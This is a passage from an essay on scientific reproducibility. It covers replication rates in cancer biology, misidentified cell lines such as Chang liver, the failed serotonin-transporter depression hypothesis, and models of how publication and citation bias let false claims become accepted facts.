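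Each experiment had to be large enough to have at least an 80% chance of detecting the effect that the original paper reported. But published effects are often too large, so the chance of detecting the true effect could be lower. In Romero and Sprenger's simulation, publication bias could make a true effect of 0.41 standard deviations look like 0.65. A replication designed to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.65 has only a little over a 40% chance of detecting the true effect of 0.41.

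Of the first five replication studies, two substantially reproduced the original findings, two gave uninterpretable results, and one failed. Erkki Ruoslahti, whose finding failed to replicate, replied that at least ten other laboratories had validated it. Mullard doesn't say how closely those laboratories followed his method, and Bayer's survey gives some reason not to rely on the number of groups alone. But if all ten tested the same claim, one failed attempt by a contract laboratory is not enough to overrule them.

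Replications cost more than expected, and by 2017 the project had cut its target to about 30 papers. The Scientist's *Study Finds Reproducibility Issues in High-Impact Cancer Papers* reports that the team gave up on many studies because it couldn't get enough information about the methods from either the papers or their authors. The team eventually repeated 50 experiments from 23 papers. If a funded team in contact with the authors can't work out how to repeat an experiment, an ordinary laboratory that tries to build on it and fails has little chance of knowing whether the problem lies in the finding or in its own method.

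The overall results came out in 2021. Of the positive effects that the team could judge by all five of its yes-or-no criteria, 40% succeeded on at least three. The median effect was 85% smaller than in the original experiments. *eLife*'s closing editorial, which The Wire Science republished as *Preclinical Research in Cancer Biology Isn't as Reproducible as It Should Be*, stressed that a failed replication doesn't mean that the original was wrong. The 40% is higher than either company's figure, but the project tested something easier, whether a particular experiment would give the same result again, while the companies wanted to know whether the finding was solid enough to build a drug on.

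Both Amgen and the cancer project chose prominent papers, so their results don't show whether ordinary biomedical research does better. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, whose results Olavo Amaral and colleagues reported in 2025, sampled experiments by Brazilian laboratories that used a few common methods, without selecting for prominence. Under each of its main criteria, fewer than half of the experiments replicated. That is well below the 61% of fruit-fly claims that were verified, although the Brazilian project repeated specific experiments and the fruit-fly project did not require that. Gorski was probably right that frontier research fails more often, but the Brazilian results suggest that novelty doesn't fully explain the failures.

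### How the percentages changed places

Bayer's figure was 20–25% and Amgen's was 11%. Mullard gives them correctly, but Errington and colleagues reversed them in their plan for the cancer project, writing that "Bayer and Amgen" had reported rates of "11% and 25%". The mistake is understandable because the references at the end of the sentence list the Amgen article first, matching the order of the percentages.

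The fruit-fly project's paper on its 1,006 claims, also published in *eLife*, reverses the figures in nearly the same words. Its next sentence cites the 2014 plan, so the numbers probably came from there. But the paper cites only the Bayer article for both percentages, so a reader can no longer tell from the order of the references what went wrong.

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026), a paper about AI systems that learn from a biased scientific literature, makes a different mistake: it states twice that Amgen reproduced 11 of 53 studies. The correct number is 6, or about 11%, so the 11 is presumably the percentage. Eleven of 53 would be 21%, nearly double the real rate, so the mistake makes cancer research look more reproducible than Amgen found it to be and slightly weakens the paper's case.

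These errors did very little harm, so using the numbers didn't expose them. Anyone can find the correct figure in the Bayer article in a minute, but people cite the two companies to show that many findings fail to replicate, and that argument works equally well whichever company had the lower rate.

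## Misidentified cell lines

Biologists who unknowingly study the wrong cells usually see nothing go wrong, whereas scientists at Amgen and Bayer saw experiments fail when they built on false findings. Since the 1950s, thousands of papers have described experiments on "liver" or "throat" cells that really came from a cervical tumour. Many of these papers appeared decades after other scientists had published evidence that the cells were misidentified.

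### How one culture replaces another

A cell line is a population of cells that descends from one tissue sample and keeps growing in the laboratory. Normal human cells eventually stop dividing, but an immortal line, often from a tumour, can supply laboratories indefinitely. The first immortal human line, HeLa, came in 1951 from the cervical cancer of Henrietta Lacks, a 31-year-old woman in Baltimore. In the early years laboratories passed cells on informally, often in thermos flasks wrapped in newspaper, as Weiskirchen (2026) recounts in *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*.

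A used pipette can carry a few HeLa cells into another culture. If they grow faster than the original cells, they eventually replace them. Fusenig, Capes-Davis and colleagues (2017) warn in *The need for a worldwide consensus for cell line authentication* that this can happen in any laboratory and often goes unnoticed. For example, if one HeLa cell lands among a million others, and HeLa cells divide every day while the others divide every two days, the ratio of HeLa to original cells doubles every two days. After 40 days about half the culture is HeLa, and after 54 days more than 99% is.

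New lines are especially vulnerable, because the original cells may be struggling to survive outside the body. A scientist who sees such a culture suddenly start to thrive will probably think she has established a new line. She announces it in a paper and sends samples to colleagues, who grow the cells and pass them on under the same name. Each new user can cite the original paper as evidence of the cells' identity, so nobody has an obvious reason to check.

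### The history of Chang liver

In the early 1950s R. Shihman Chang started a culture from a patient's liver biopsy. He wanted the cells only for growing viruses, so he didn't record the patient's age, sex, race or diagnosis. He was also working with HeLa at the time, as Hall points out in *The Notorious Chang Liver*, so HeLa cells may well have taken over before there was a liver line. In 1962 the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), a cell bank, received the line to distribute to other scientists. Many of them wanted a model of normal human liver, which was very hard to find.

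In 1967 Stanley Gartler, a geneticist at the University of Washington, reported that 18 supposedly separate cell lines, including Chang liver, had the same inherited forms of two enzymes as HeLa. The 18 came from independent sources, so Gartler concluded that HeLa had overgrown each one separately, according to Lab Manager's *Pseudoscience Is Stripped of Its Mask*. In 1974 Chang sent a culture to Walter Nelson-Rees at the University of California, who found HeLa's distinctive chromosomes in it. ATCC staff confirmed this in the cell bank's own stock two years later.

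Chang disputed the verdict in a 1977 letter to *Science*, pointing out that other researchers had found liver-like properties in the cells. One group had detected a protein identical to human serum albumin, which the liver makes, and another had found a liver enzyme that HeLa cells tested alongside did not produce. Nelson-Rees replied that other cultures taken over by HeLa had shown equally surprising properties. Two supposed breast lines made a milk protein, and a supposed prostate line had enzymes typical of the prostate. He thought HeLa cells could develop such traits after long cultivation.

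Chang's argument was reasonable at the time, because the genetic match could still have been a coincidence. A 1977 study of seven enzymes estimated that 1.3% of people would have the same combination as HeLa. But in Mayo's terms, finding a liver protein was not a severe test of whether the cells came from a liver, since HeLa cells might have made it too. Researchers who believed they had liver cells also had little reason to test for milk proteins.

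Nelson-Rees identified more than 40 contaminated cultures and published lists of them, including a major one in *Science* in 1981. Weiskirchen writes that Nelson-Rees and Gartler met with disbelief and resentment, and that *Nature* accused Nelson-Rees of vigilantism.

DNA profiling settled the question. At certain places in human DNA, a sequence of two to six letters repeats, and the number of repeats varies between people. A short tandem repeat (STR) profile lists the repeat counts at several of these places. Under the current American standard, two lines match if at least 80% of their counts agree across at least 13 places. The 80% threshold allows for some mutation in culture. The chance that two unrelated people have the same profile at all 13 places is a few in a thousand trillion. In 2001 John Masters and colleagues showed that Chang liver's profile matched HeLa's.

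Researchers kept using Chang liver as a liver model even though the cells are HeLa. Hall searched titles and abstracts from 2000 to 2016 and found 352 articles that made this mistake. Only one abstract identified the cells as HeLa, and the number of articles per year seemed to be rising slightly. ATCC still sells the line, now as "HeLa [Chang Liver]" with a warning in the catalogue, but a scientist who gets the cells from another laboratory may never see the catalogue.

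Chang liver isn't unusual. Vaughan, Glänzel and colleagues (2017), in *Widespread use of misidentified cell line KB (HeLa)*, studied KB, a supposed mouth cancer line that Gartler had also shown to be misidentified. They found 574 articles from 2000 to 2014 that gave the false origin and 57 that gave the true one.

### Why decades of use did not expose the error

Suppose a toxicologist gives Chang liver cells increasing doses of a drug and records how many die. She will get a smooth curve, and the same curve next month. Another laboratory with the same stock will confirm it. Her measurements are correct, and her only mistake is to treat them as evidence about the liver, because the cells are not liver cells.

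Souren, Fusenig and colleagues (2022), in *Cell line authentication*, write that results from known misidentified lines "can be reproduced, but are meaningless". "Meaningless" is too strong, because the results may accurately describe HeLa, but they can indeed be reproduced. The chance of a visible failure in the exposure formula is therefore close to zero, so even thousands of uses hardly make exposure more likely.

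A direct replication wouldn't have helped much either. Careful replicators try to use the original materials, as the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology did where it could, so they would repeat the experiment on the same mislabelled cells unless they also tested the DNA. Guttinger's positive controls have a similar weakness, because a check for albumin might pass on mislabelled cells, as Chang's defenders had found.

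A conceptual replication in a different line has a better chance, but only if the second line really is different. ALVA-31 was announced in 1993 as a new prostate cancer line, but in 2001 it turned out to be an older prostate line called PC-3. In *The ghosts of HeLa*, Horbach and Halffman (2017) found researchers who had repeated their ALVA-31 experiments in other prostate lines "to exclude a cell type-specific effect", but one of those lines was PC-3, so they were comparing the cells with themselves. Chang liver, the "throat" line HEp-2 and the "intestinal" line Intestine 407 are all HeLa, so someone who confirms a result in all three may wrongly believe that it holds across three organs.

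If results differ between two liver lines, a biologist can easily attribute this to differences between patients or tumours. Gartler and Nelson-Rees exposed the mistake by checking the cells' identity, which an ordinary experiment on liver function doesn't require.

Many researchers kept using misidentified lines even after someone had traced the error and made it public. When the thyroid cancer specialist Kenneth Ain learned that lines he had distributed were false, he stopped sending them out and wrote to 69 investigators in 14 countries who had received them. Two replied, according to Discover's *The Dirty Little Secret of Cancer Research*, and one of the lines appeared in a thyroid cancer paper as late as 2013. So all four links can hold without correcting belief if the people who use a finding don't hear about the error or don't act on it.

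### How much of the literature is affected

The *Register of Misidentified Cell Lines* (2026) is the standard list. The International Cell Line Authentication Committee (ICLAC), a group of volunteers, reviews the evidence for each entry. Version 14, from February 2026, lists 608 lines. No authentic stock is known for 560 of them, and HeLa is the contaminant in 145 entries. The register can include only lines that somebody has tested, so it doesn't show how many other lines are misidentified.

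Horbach and Halffman searched for papers that used the 451 lines listed in an earlier version as having no authentic stock. First, they looked for the paper that had announced each line, found it for 255 lines, and collected every article that cited those papers. Then they searched titles, abstracts and keywords in 25 research fields for the names of the lines, leaving out names with other common meanings. They checked random samples by hand and found that about 6.5% of the articles did not belong. The researchers put the maximum share at 10%.

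They found 32,755 articles and estimated that these had received more than 500,000 citations, excluding self-citations. Their abstract describes this as half a million citing papers, but the number of papers is probably smaller, because one paper can cite several of the articles. However, both searches would have missed any paper that named its cell line only in the methods section and didn't cite the paper that announced the line.

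Horbach and Halffman estimated that the 32,755 articles make up a little under 0.8% of the literature on cells. They defined that literature as every article in those 25 fields with a word beginning with "cell" in its title, abstract or keywords, which came to about 4.5 to 5 million articles. Many of those can't have used a cell line, so the share among papers that did must be considerably higher.

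In *Incidences of problematic cell lines are lower in papers that use RRIDs*, Babic, Capes-Davis and colleagues (2019) used software to read the methods sections of about two million open-access papers. They counted only papers that named a cell line, and they used a broader list of problem lines. The table shows how much the estimates depend on what researchers count.

| Source | What it counted | Share |
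|---|---|---|
| Horbach and Halffman | Articles using known false lines, among all articles on cells | Just under 0.8% |
| Babic and colleagues | Papers naming at least one line on the problem list, among papers naming any line | 16.1% |
| Babic and colleagues | Lines on the problem list, among all lines named | 8.7% |
| Souren and colleagues | Misidentified human lines in manuscripts considered by one cancer journal, 2018–2021 | 5.2% |

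Horbach and Halffman found no decline over time in the number of articles using misidentified cell lines, and 57% of the articles they found dated from 2000 or later. But biologists were publishing more articles overall, so the share using misidentified lines could have fallen while the number rose. Babic and colleagues measured that share and found that it appeared to rise from 1997 to 2012 and to fall slightly from 2013 to 2018, though neither trend was strong. The claim that the problem is not improving is therefore well supported for the number of articles but doubtful for the share.

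More recent figures are patchy. Weiskirchen's 2026 review says that roughly one line in five is misidentified, but it still relies on the 2017 count for the effect on the literature. *Cell line authentication* (Ralston and Haskayne, 2026) reports that NorthGene, a commercial testing company, checked 1,328 immortal human lines and found 4.7% misidentified in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. Customers chose which lines to send, and the company has an interest in testing, so the fall may not reflect laboratories in general. None of the misidentified lines was on the register, which suggests that the mix-ups had happened recently in the laboratories that grew them.

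Some of the old errors are still spreading. The 2024 review *Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines* found that the number of papers using eight HeLa-contaminated lines as models of upper throat cancer kept rising after the contamination was announced, as did citations of those papers.

### Whether the origin of the cells matters

Gartler himself suggested in 1968 that the origin of the cells might not affect some experiments. Chang only needed cells that viruses could infect, and HeLa cells are good for that. A scientist who uses a cell line only to make a protein may not care which organ it came from. Some mix-ups, as with ALVA-31, involve cells from two patients with the same disease, so the results may still apply to that disease.

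Babic and colleagues provide the best evidence for this reply. They examined 50 uses of lines on the problem list. In 13 of them the line was SH-SY5Y, which had been contaminated in a different laboratory from the one that created it, and 11 of these 13 papers said that their cells came directly from a stock centre with authentic ones. Another 11 of the uses involved a line that had been assigned to the wrong type of liver cancer. Only about 10 of the 50 seemed to need a closer look.

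If the same fifth applied to the whole literature, 1.7% of the lines that papers name would need checking, not 8.7%. That is probably too optimistic, because the researchers who wrote these papers had to look up an identifier and would normally have seen a warning. The list used to count the lines also included some with authentic stock, which Horbach and Halffman left out. So it would be wrong to apply the one-fifth figure to the 32,755 articles.

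The reply fails for papers whose conclusions are about a particular organ, such as the 352 that used Chang liver as a liver model. It also fails for much of the work on MDA-MB-435, which scientists long believed to be a breast cancer line. Its DNA is indistinguishable from that of a melanoma line. Work on MDA-MB-435 led to more than 1,200 publications between 1982 and 2016, many of them used in preclinical research. A drug that works on these cells may be worth testing against melanoma, but the experiment is poor evidence that the drug would help against breast cancer.

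Estimates of the cost of misidentified cell lines often don't separate the money spent on studies that used them from the money wasted. According to Souren and colleagues, Christopher Korch and Amanda Capes-Davis calculated that about $990 million went into 9,894 papers that used HEp-2 or Intestine 407. That is the cost of the research, some of which may have produced good results. Weiskirchen's abstract links faulty cell stocks to a loss of $28 billion a year in the United States, but the body of the review gives that figure for irreproducible research in general, with cell lines as one part of it.

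Horbach and Halffman accept that many of the articles contain no serious error, but they want journals to add a warning to each one. Without a warning, every reader has to look up the cells and work out whether the mistake matters. Horbach and Halffman found citations in psychiatry, engineering and agricultural science, where readers are unlikely to know that the register exists. A notice that states the cells' real origin would also preserve useful data, since a good experiment on supposed liver cells can still provide valid results about HeLa.

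### What reduced the problem

Since 2010 the *International Journal of Cancer* has required authors to prove the identity of every human cell line they use. Other journals and funders had declined to join a common policy, arguing that the responsibility lay with authors and reviewers. The journal asks for a recent DNA profile or proof of purchase from a reliable bank, and a qualified editor checks the documents before peer review. Between July 2018 and June 2021 it considered 747 manuscripts with data on 4,138 human lines. About 65% of the manuscripts arrived without valid documents, and the editors found 216 misidentified lines. They rejected 35 manuscripts for severe problems, including six with clearly falsified documents.

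The rule keeps many errors out of this journal, but not out of the literature. Souren and colleagues followed 63 manuscripts with serious cell line problems that the journal had rejected. Fifty later appeared in other journals, and 45 of those still contained data from the misidentified lines, even though the editors had told the authors what was wrong. In five cases the authors had relabeled a known false line as a different one. Better information would not have stopped these authors, but a similar check at the next journal might have.

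Funders can address misidentification before an experiment begins. The US National Institutes of Health tightened its authentication guidelines in 2015, and the German Wilhelm Sander Foundation and Cancer Research UK also ask applicants for proof that their lines are authentic. Such policies may have contributed to the slight fall in the use of problem lines after 2012, but the fall began before the American guidelines and also followed the founding of ICLAC. Testing is still far from routine. A 2026 review of 359 papers on an Alzheimer's-related protein, *Limitations and Strengths of the SH‐SY5Y Neuroblastoma Cell Line as a Model*, found that only two reported authenticating the cells.

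A cheaper measure is to make authors look up their cell lines. A Research Resource Identifier (RRID) is a unique code for a material such as a cell line or an antibody. To find the code, an author normally visits a database that shows a warning if the line is on the problem list. Babic and colleagues found that 3.3% of the lines that authors had identified by RRID (50 of 1,502) were on the list, compared with 8.7% in the general literature.

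The size of this difference depends on how the software matches names. The 8.7% includes names that differ from the list only in hyphens, spaces or similar characters. If only exact matches count, the general figure for 2016 to 2018 is 5.25%, so the rate with RRIDs is about 37% lower rather than 62%. Exact matching misses some real uses, so the true difference is probably between the two.

Careful authors may also be more likely to use RRIDs. Babic and colleagues found that the journals that published papers with RRIDs weren't unusually good. Across all papers in those journals, 17.1% named a problem line, slightly more than the 16.1% average. But authors in the same journal may still differ, and some may have seen the warning and left out the RRID. Anita Bandrowski, who led the study, told Retraction Watch in *Can a nudge stop researchers from using the wrong cell lines* (2019) that she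 would love to see a randomized trial but thought it would be hard to get enough papers.

The warning also tends to come when the author is writing up the work, after the laboratory has spent the money. And it works only for lines that have already been reported as false. About 40% of the misidentified lines that the *International Journal of Cancer* caught had not been, so only a DNA test could have revealed them. Even a DNA test can fail if nobody has published a profile to compare the result with. The journal once received a profile for a supposed lung cancer line, SPC-A1, that matched nothing in the databases, so the cells seemed unique. Two years later, the editors compared it with an updated database and found that the cells came from a liver cancer.

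## How a false claim comes to be accepted: the serotonin transporter gene and depression

Other laboratories could repeat the results of researchers who mistook HeLa cells for liver cells, but attempts to replicate a claimed link between the serotonin transporter gene and depression often failed. Hundreds of studies in psychiatric genetics built on the claim anyway. Researchers could usually find something in their data that seemed to support it, and the papers that contradicted it persuaded few people.

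### The gene and the claim

Nerve cells signal to one another with serotonin, and a protein called the serotonin transporter then takes it back up. Many antidepressants block this protein. In twin studies, genes account for a little over a third of the variation in people's risk of depression, so the transporter's gene was an obvious candidate. In 1996 Klaus-Peter Lesch and colleagues described a common difference in the DNA that controls how active the gene is. Everyone inherits two copies of this stretch, each either short or long, and the short version makes the gene less active. Early studies linked the short version to depression, but later results conflicted.

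Caspi and colleagues (2003), in *Influence of Life Stress on Depression*, proposed an explanation for the disagreement. If the short version makes people more vulnerable to stress but does not cause depression by itself, a study that ignores stress could easily miss its effect. Their data came from a group of 1,037 people in Dunedin, New Zealand, whom researchers had followed since age three. For 847 members of the group, they counted stressful events between the ages of 21 and 26, such as trouble with work, housing or relationships. Among people with four or more events, 33% of those with at least one short copy had been depressed in the past year, compared with 17% of those with two long copies. The gene had no direct association with depression.

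Only 29 people with two long copies had been through four or more events, so 17% means about five cases of depression, and 33% would have meant nine or ten. The statistical evidence was also weak. Caspi and colleagues tested the combination of gene and stress against six measures of depression, then tested the gene with childhood maltreatment in place of adult stress. Most of the seven p-values were 0.02, 0.05 or just above, and the lowest was about 0.01. In a study with an 80% chance of detecting its effect, about half the p-values would fall below 0.005. All seven tests used the same people, so chance could have raised all the p-values together, but the results look more like those of a study too small for its question.

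Caspi and colleagues took some care. They asked friends and relatives about each person's mood, in case people with a short copy merely complained more. They also checked whether stress after age 21 was associated with depression at 18 or 21. It wasn't, as expected if stress was the cause. They wrote that speculating about clinical uses would be premature until someone had replicated the findings.

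### Why follow-up studies kept finding something

By July 2018 the paper had more than 8,000 citations. The short and long versions of the gene featured in about 38% of studies of depression and *candidate genes*, which are genes that researchers test because a theory suggests they matter. According to the review *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a 2013 search for articles on depression and genetic association returned more than 1,500 results. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, and few groups agreed with each other.

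Most of these studies were far too small. A review of 103 psychiatric studies of genes and environments from 2000 to 2009 found a median sample of 345 people. The strongest variant in a later survey of the whole genome raised the odds of depression by only 4.4%, and a study would need about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 345 people, the chance is about 6%. A variant with no effect would pass the usual 5% threshold almost as often, so a positive result from a study of that size is very little evidence that the variant matters. This would not hold if genes had much larger effects in combination with stress than on their own, as Caspi and colleagues had proposed.

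Yet 65% of the 103 studies reported positive results. Flexible analysis helps explain why. A researcher testing whether the short version makes people vulnerable to stress can compare people with no short copies to everyone else, people with two to everyone else, or all three groups. She can measure depression by diagnosis, symptoms, number of episodes or suicidal thoughts, and stress by recent events, childhood abuse or poverty. That makes 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 analyses. As in Mayo's hormone therapy example, each one adds to the chance of a false alarm, which would reach 84% if they were independent. The analyses overlap, so the real chance is lower, but she can raise it by also looking at women separately or trying a different variant in the same gene. She can reach a positive result without being dishonest if she believes that the analysis that worked was the right one.

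When a study failed to replicate the finding, researchers had reasonable explanations. Caspi and colleagues had supplied one in advance, writing that candidate genes may fail to replicate if people in different samples face different risks. Others suggested that researchers were studying the right gene but the wrong variant. These explanations led researchers to form new hypotheses about the gene instead of doubting its role. In terms of the four links, many people used the finding, but their analyses often hid its failure, and they seldom traced the failures they did see to the finding itself.

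Pooling the studies didn't settle the matter. *The Genetics of Major Depression* lists five meta-analyses of a direct link between the short version and depression. Three found a statistically significant link and two did not, so believers and sceptics could each cite support. The estimated increases in the odds of depression ranged from 5% to 20%. Selective publication could also have produced a small positive average without any real effect, as it did in Romero and Sprenger's simulations.

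### A test on hundreds of thousands of people

In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues published a dedicated test of the whole line of research. In the literature from 1991 to 2016, they found 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times in connection with depression. For 16 of these genes, researchers had focused mainly on one variant. Border's team publicly registered its main analyses and then tested these variants in samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people, drawn from an international genetics consortium and the UK Biobank, a large British health study.

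To give the old claims the best chance of being confirmed, the team used eight measures of depression, including lifetime diagnosis, current severity and number of episodes, and five measures of adversity, including childhood abuse, adult trauma and local poverty. It also used a lenient significance threshold, 0.05 divided by 16, which corrected for the number of variants but not for the roughly 40 tests of each. With about 635 tests, chance alone would produce around two significant results if the tests were independent. The team found one, a tiny effect of a different gene, COMT, on current severity.

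The serotonin transporter variant was no more strongly associated with depression than chance would predict. The smallest p-value for a direct effect was 0.138. The smallest in 32 tests of its interaction with adversity was 0.041, and 32 independent tests of a variant with no effect would produce one at least that small about three times in four. Childhood abuse raised the odds of a lifetime diagnosis of depression by about 66%, and the short version did not detectably change that increase. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. One of them, DRD2, was associated with depression in the consortium's data but not in the Biobank's.

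The measures could detect a real cause of depression, since every kind of adversity had a large effect. Border's team also checked that its sample could replicate findings from genome-wide surveys, which test millions of variants without selecting any in advance. Of the 16 strongest variants in the consortium's survey, three replicated in the Biobank. The team had expected two to seven, given such small effects.

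### What defenders replied

Defenders blamed earlier failures in large samples on whole-genome surveys, which they said couldn't measure variants that differ in length, set the threshold for significance too high, and ignored stress. Border's team addressed all three objections. It inferred the length of the transporter variant from neighbouring DNA, a method that was right about 92% of the time in people whose variant length was known.

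The best reply is that careful interviews in a small study may find an effect that poor data hide in a large one. Large studies often use short questionnaires, and the Biobank asked people to remember events from decades earlier. About 59% of participants counted as having experienced trauma in adulthood, which is suspiciously high. Border's team simulated how such errors would affect the results, assuming a real effect just large enough for a study of 1,000 people to have an even chance of finding it. An analysis of the Biobank sample would still detect that effect almost every time, even if a coin toss had decided half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma.

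This is convincing about random error, but less so if the gene matters only for a kind of stress that the Biobank didn't measure, such as money trouble in one's early twenties. Some defenders had said that the effect was specific to certain stressors or to a first episode of depression. But narrowing the claim this way removes most of what made it interesting. The defence also doesn't cover childhood maltreatment, which was one of Caspi and colleagues' own results and which Border's team tested fairly directly. An earlier collaboration, which registered its analysis in advance and pooled data from 38,802 people, also failed to support the interaction with stressful events. It's reasonable to conclude that the original claim was false, though nobody can rule out a much smaller or narrower effect.

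Most of the evidence against the claim came from people who weren't building on it. The surveys of the whole genome weren't based on candidate genes, and Border's study was designed to check the claim. Researchers had used the claim for sixteen years, with mixed results, and had cited it many times.

Belief in large effects from single genes has weakened a good deal, but researchers have not entirely stopped testing candidate genes for them. *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression* (Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues, 2022) covered studies published between 2012 and 2019. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* describes a candidate-gene study that found no significant associations, and cites Border's results as a reason to move away from the approach. A more recent review, *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*,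 accepts that a single common variant is unlikely to have a large and reliable interaction with something like exercise, but still treats the old kind of result as worth discussing.

### A model of how claims become facts

Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, asked how a false claim could survive repeated testing. They use *canonization* to mean the process by which a claim becomes an accepted fact. Scientists then take it for granted, textbooks stop mentioning alternatives, and journal editors lose interest in studies that merely confirm it.

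In their model, researchers test one claim repeatedly, usually by different methods. They publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones. Readers know the usual error rates and update their belief correctly after each publication, except that they don't realise negative results are missing. Testing stops when belief in the claim rises high enough for the community to accept it or falls low enough for the community to reject it.

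Suppose each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a true effect. A positive result is then 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the claim's odds by 16. A negative result has a probability of 20% if the claim is true and 95% if it is false, so it divides the odds by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. It therefore takes about 1.8 negative results to cancel one positive result (ln 16 / ln 4.75 = 1.78).

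If the claim is false, researchers will get 19 negative results for every positive one. If they publish every result, belief in the claim collapses. To keep belief from rising, readers need to see at least 1.78 of every 19 negative results, or about 9.4%. If researchers publish a smaller share, belief in the false claim will tend to grow as evidence accumulates.

Suppose 100 tests of a false claim produce 5 positive and 95 negative results, and readers begin with even odds that the claim is true. If researchers publish the 5 positive results and 5 of the negative ones, the odds become 16⁵ × 0.21⁵, or roughly 430 to 1 in favour, and readers are 99.8% sure that the claim is true. If researchers publish the 5 positive results and 19 of the negative ones, the odds become about 7 million to 1 against.

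Readers who knew how many negative results were missing would draw the opposite conclusion from the first ten papers. If only about 5% of negative results are published, a positive publication is weak evidence, because a false claim would also produce many of them. Each one should only about double the odds that the claim is true, while each negative publication should divide those odds by nearly 40. These five positive and five negative papers would then leave odds of more than 3 million to 1 against the claim. However, Nissen and colleagues point out that researchers usually can't tell how strong publication bias is in their field.

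Researchers must publish 9% of their negative results to stop belief in a false claim from rising on average, and this break-even share is close to a best case. Lower power raises it, because a negative result from a weak study is weaker evidence against the claim. Flexible analysis also raises it, because researchers get more false positives than readers allow for. The table gives break-even shares calculated from the model's equations, with readers assuming a false-positive rate of 5% throughout.

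| Power of each test | Real false-positive rate 5% | Real rate 10% | Real rate 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9% | 20% | 59% |
| 60% | 15% | 32% | 96% |
| 35% | 27% | 57% | Belief rises even at 100% |

Evidence on the actual share of negative results that are published is scarce, because measuring it requires knowing about the unpublished studies. Nissen and colleagues use trials of antidepressants registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of 38 positive trials, 37 were published as positive. Of 24 negative trials, only 3 were published as negative, and 5 more were published with a positive spin. Negative trials were therefore published as negative at about 13% of the rate at which positive trials were published as positive. That would be just enough with 80% power and an actual error rate of 5%, but too little for every other combination in the table.

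In the model, true claims almost always win acceptance, so the main danger is that false ones do too. Readers' initial beliefs usually make little difference. Demanding more evidence doesn't reliably help either. If publications push belief the wrong way on average, requiring more of them makes a false claim more likely to be accepted. This happened when the false-positive rate was 25% and fewer than about 30% of negative results were published.

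Some other modellers have argued that scientists do better by publishing selectively, partly because nobody can read everything. Nissen and colleagues reply that one such model judges a claim only by the number of positive results minus the number of negative ones. It therefore treats three positive and four negative results the same as a single negative result. But with the error rates above, the seven studies leave odds of 8 to 1 in favour of the claim, while the single study leaves odds of nearly 5 to 1 against it. The group found no advantage in leaving negative results out, apart from saving the work of writing and reading them.

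The model leaves out some things that would help scientists reject false claims. Researchers often lose interest in a claim that produces conflicting results, so a false claim may fade away. If a study can be positive in either direction, chance will produce false positives in both, and a meta-analysis will show that they disagree. Nissen and colleagues also expect a false claim to conflict with other facts eventually, as Hull argued. They apply the model only to modest claims that scientists settle with one or two dozen studies, and not to claims like the link between smoking and cancer, which has survived a huge amount of research and well-funded opposition.

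### How citations gave a claim authority

The readers in the model see every published study and weigh them fairly, but real scientists mostly learn about a claim from the papers that cite it. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced this process for one claim about a muscle disease.

Sporadic inclusion body myositis causes muscle fibres to degenerate. Many researchers believed that the fibres produce the Alzheimer's protein beta-amyloid and that it damages them. Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard, searched the medical literature up to October 2007 and found 242 papers that made statements about whether beta-amyloid and related molecules are abnormally present in these fibres. He recorded each statement and the papers it cited, which gave him a network of 675 citations. He classified papers by whether they contained original data on the claim, and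 citations by whether they supported it. A colleague checked his records for 17% of the papers.

He then ranked the papers by authority, using a method like the ones search engines use to find important web pages. The ten most authoritative papers all supported the claim. Only four contained original data from patients' muscle, and all four came from the same laboratory. Two of these probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other.

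Six other papers had original data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the rest, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Two more came from the laboratory that had written the four supportive papers. It had found some of the same molecules in regenerating muscle from patients with other diseases, so the molecules might not have been specific to this disease.

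Greenberg calls the neglect of such papers *citation bias*. Of 214 citations to the original data, 94% went to the four supportive papers and 6% to the six critical ones. The bias seemed to be against the results rather than the researchers, because the laboratory neglected its own critical work. It cited original data on beta-amyloid 104 times but never cited its own paper showing that immune cells produced the protein in all inflammatory muscle diseases.

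*Amplification* happens when papers without relevant data spread a claim by citing one another. Suppose a review cites four experiments and ten later papers cite the review. These 14 citations create 40 chains from a later paper to an experiment, without any new experiments. In Greenberg's network, supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while supportive chains grew 777-fold to 220,553. Chains multiply quickly in any growing literature, so their number alone doesn't show that anything went wrong. A better sign of a problem is that 95% of them passed through four reviews by a single research group. Papers also cited animal and cell-culture studies as authorities, although those studies could not show whether the protein was present in patients' muscle.

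Greenberg's third category, *invention*, covers citations that create a fact the cited papers didn't establish. One paper suggested that deposits of beta-amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper stated flatly that the deposits come before other damage, and cited the first paper as support. Of 37 citations for this idea about timing, nine led to papers that didn't discuss timing. In a related practice, which Greenberg counts separately, three reviews cited a study as confirming the main claim when it had found none of the molecules in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

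The distortions also appeared in funded grant proposals. Greenberg asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 successful proposals and received nine. Eight of those nine contained biased citation or invention, and some used it to justify the proposed experiments. Researchers had good reasons to repeat the distortions, since a proposal needs a strong hypothesis based on the literature. Many may also not have known about the critical papers, because the reviews didn't mention them.

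Greenberg studied whether belief in the claim had a sound basis, not whether the claim was true. He picked a single claim in his own specialty, so his results don't show how common such networks are. He found serious technical problems in the supportive studies as well, and nobody had published a rebuttal of the critical ones. This weakens a defense that believers might offer, that the critical studies used less sensitive methods and deserved less attention. When he simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged comparable critical evidence, five of the six neglected papers became authorities. The debate about the disease has continued since. Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues (2015) argued in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis* that inflammation comes before degeneration.

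### Would publishing more negative results have helped?

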